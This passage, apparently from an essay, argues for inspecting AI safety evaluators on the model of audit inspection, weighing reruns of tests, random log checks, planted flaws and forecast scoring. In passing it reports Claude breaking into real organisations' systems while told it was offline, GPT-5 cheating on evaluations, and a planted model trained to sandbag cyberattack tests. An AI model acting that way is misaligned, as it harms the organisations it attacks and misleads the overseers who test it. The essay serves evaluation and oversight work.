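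Computers produce most of an evaluation's raw record automatically, so it is harder to leave out than an auditor's notes. Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests show both the value and the limits of these logs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests, built by an outside partner, in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and it broke into real organisations' systems. A tidy test plan would have wrongly recorded that Claude had no internet access.

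Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three such incidents. In August, while assembling records for METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity. No audit firm could reread its old files on that scale. But a company using its own model to look for its own models' misconduct isn't an independent check, and the first scan missed the fourth incident even though the logs already existed.

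Evaluators have no settled equivalent of a restatement to show that they missed something. A model wrongly called safe may cause no harm for years, and if an evaluator wrongly calls a model dangerous, the developer may add safeguards that keep the mistake from being discovered. Serious incidents are the closest substitute. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The lack of incidents is useful evidence about common problems, but it can't do much to rule out a rare catastrophe. Without restatements to count, researchers would have trouble showing that any extra hours evaluators worked were worthwhile.

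Finally, an AI model can write a full file in minutes. In the earlier example, documentation did harm because the partner spent their one spare hour on it instead of on judgment. If a model does the writing, much of that harm disappears, and an inspected evaluator might have as much time to think as before.

Evaluators who have models write their memos may also lose the benefit of writing them. An evaluator who has to explain why the 30 crashes don't matter might notice that most of them came late in an attack. A model asked to defend the 6 percent figure will write a fluent paragraph whether or not the crashes came late. A thoughtful memo used to be some evidence that a person had thought about the problem, because it was hard to write one without thinking. Inspectors who still treat memos as evidence of thought will reward evaluators for very little. Evaluators could instead use models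 to read all 200 logs and point out the odd ones. Whether they use models for this or for writing memos will probably depend on what inspectors ask to see.

Several steps in the prediction have evidence behind them only for auditors.

| Step in the argument | What supports it |
|---|---|
| People move effort toward work they expect someone to inspect | Experiments, and records of real audits |
| Inspected auditors document more | Interviews and surveys, with limited experimental support |
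| The extra documentation crowds out judgment | Mostly auditors' opinions |
| Evaluators are short of time and would fear findings | Inference, stronger for the shortage of time than for the fear |
| Inspectors would judge evaluators mainly from files | Inference, and it depends on rules that nobody has written |
| Evaluators would write defensively | Inference from all of these |

The fifth step matters most because regulators still have a choice about it. An inspector who can rerun an evaluator's tests has little need to rely on the written account, unlike a PCAOB inspector. If inspectors read the account anyway because that takes less effort, evaluators seem likely to drift toward paperwork. Their reports would probably be machine-written and extremely long, and fewer evaluators would have to work long hours to produce them.

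### Remedies applied to one evaluation

In the evaluation of the model that attacks networks, the most valuable check also takes fairly little effort. An inspector would have an independent evaluator fix the software and repeat the 30 crashed attempts, which is 15 percent of the original work. If nine now succeed, the total is 21 out of 200, or 10.5 percent, and the model has crossed the threshold. If two succeed, the original opinion stands. The inspector would learn more from either result than from a memo about the crashes.

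Re-performance requires the developer's cooperation. The developer may have retired the model or changed its safeguards, and may not want to give a second outsider the same access. A regulator could require developers to keep tested versions available to inspectors for a fixed period, much as audit firms must keep their files for seven years.

Unpredictable selection would stop evaluators from saving their best work for the inspector, as audit teams did when they could foresee an internal inspection. The inspector would choose the evaluation only after the evaluator had locked the file, and would then pick some attempts at random to read in full. With ten of the 188 failed attempts, the chance of seeing at least one crash is

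1 − (158/188 × 157/187 × … × 149/179) ≈ 83 percent

The evaluator can't know which ten the inspector will open, so the only safe way to prepare is to score all of them properly. A leak of the inspector's selections, like the one KPMG received, would also be much less useful, because any edit to a locked log would create a mismatch with the developer's copy.

Inspectors could also plant flaws. Suppose that, with the help of one senior person at the evaluator, an inspector changes the scores of ten attempts before the evaluator's internal review. The reviewer catches six of them, along with three genuine mistakes. If the reviewer is equally good at spotting both kinds, the number of genuine mistakes is about

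3 / 0.6 = 5

so roughly two remain. The numbers are too small for more than a rough estimate, and planted errors are often easier to spot than real ones. A harder test would be to supply a version of the model that its developer has trained to hold back during cyberattacks, and see whether the evaluator notices. Somebody has to remove every planted flaw before the evaluator gives an opinion, and evaluators may resent the trick unless they have agreed to it in advance.

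The last remedy is to give evaluators credit for recording their doubts. Before anyone repeats the crashed attempts, the evaluator might record a 25 percent chance that the model will reach the threshold. Under the PCAOB's approach, this could look like an admission that the evidence was insufficient. An inspector could instead score such forecasts after the reruns by the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the model reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, and a lower score is better.

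| Recorded chance | Score if the model reaches the threshold | Score if it doesn't | Average, if the true chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75² = 0.5625 | 0.25² = 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| 5% | 0.95² = 0.9025 | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 0.2275 |

On average, the evaluator scores better by admitting the doubt than by feigning confidence. But the overconfident evaluator gets the better score three times out of four, so the inspector would have to score many evaluations to tell the two apart. The inspector would also have to do this every year, because experiments with auditors suggest that rewarding scepticism only occasionally can backfire. Scoring works only where a rerun can settle the question, which rules out forecasts about whether a model would ever try to escape human control.

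### Why evaluators still need documentation standards

All of these remedies depend on records. Repeating an attack requires the prompts, the software settings and the exact version of the model, and checking the scoring requires the logs. Evaluators don't always publish this material. Cotra notes that METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not METR's prompts or code, although METR was trying to be as open as it could.

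The simplest kind of paperwork has sometimes been useful too. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR had the company answer an "assurance checklist". METR reported in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that its test results weren't misleading. The answers were OpenAI's own claims, but they covered matters that METR could not easily have tested from outside. Besides using the checklist, METR had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review detected many cases of the model cheating.

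Records also help the people who prepare them. Anthropic found the transcripts behind the fourth cybersecurity incident because it was assembling a file for an outsider. METR caught the miscounted survey answer because it could compare Anthropic's summary with the responses. In both cases, documentation improved the work itself, as defenders of PCAOB inspection have said it does.

Cotra's argument raises a harder objection, that it may be too early to write a detailed standard. If nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, the standard would require evaluators to document methods that may not work. They would have good reason to keep using those methods after better ones appeared, because the old ones would be safe from criticism. Cotra would rather have evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and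 tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. Outsiders could then scrutinize evaluators without an official list of required documents, but confidentiality limits what evaluators can publish, as Anthropic's redactions in November showed.

A standard could avoid most of this problem by requiring complete raw records but little written explanation. Evaluators would have to keep all logs, prompts, settings and scores in a form that someone else can run, and lock them before giving an opinion. A named person might also have to write a page or two explaining the reasoning behind the judgment most likely to be wrong. In the invented evaluation, that explanation would be about the 30 crashes.
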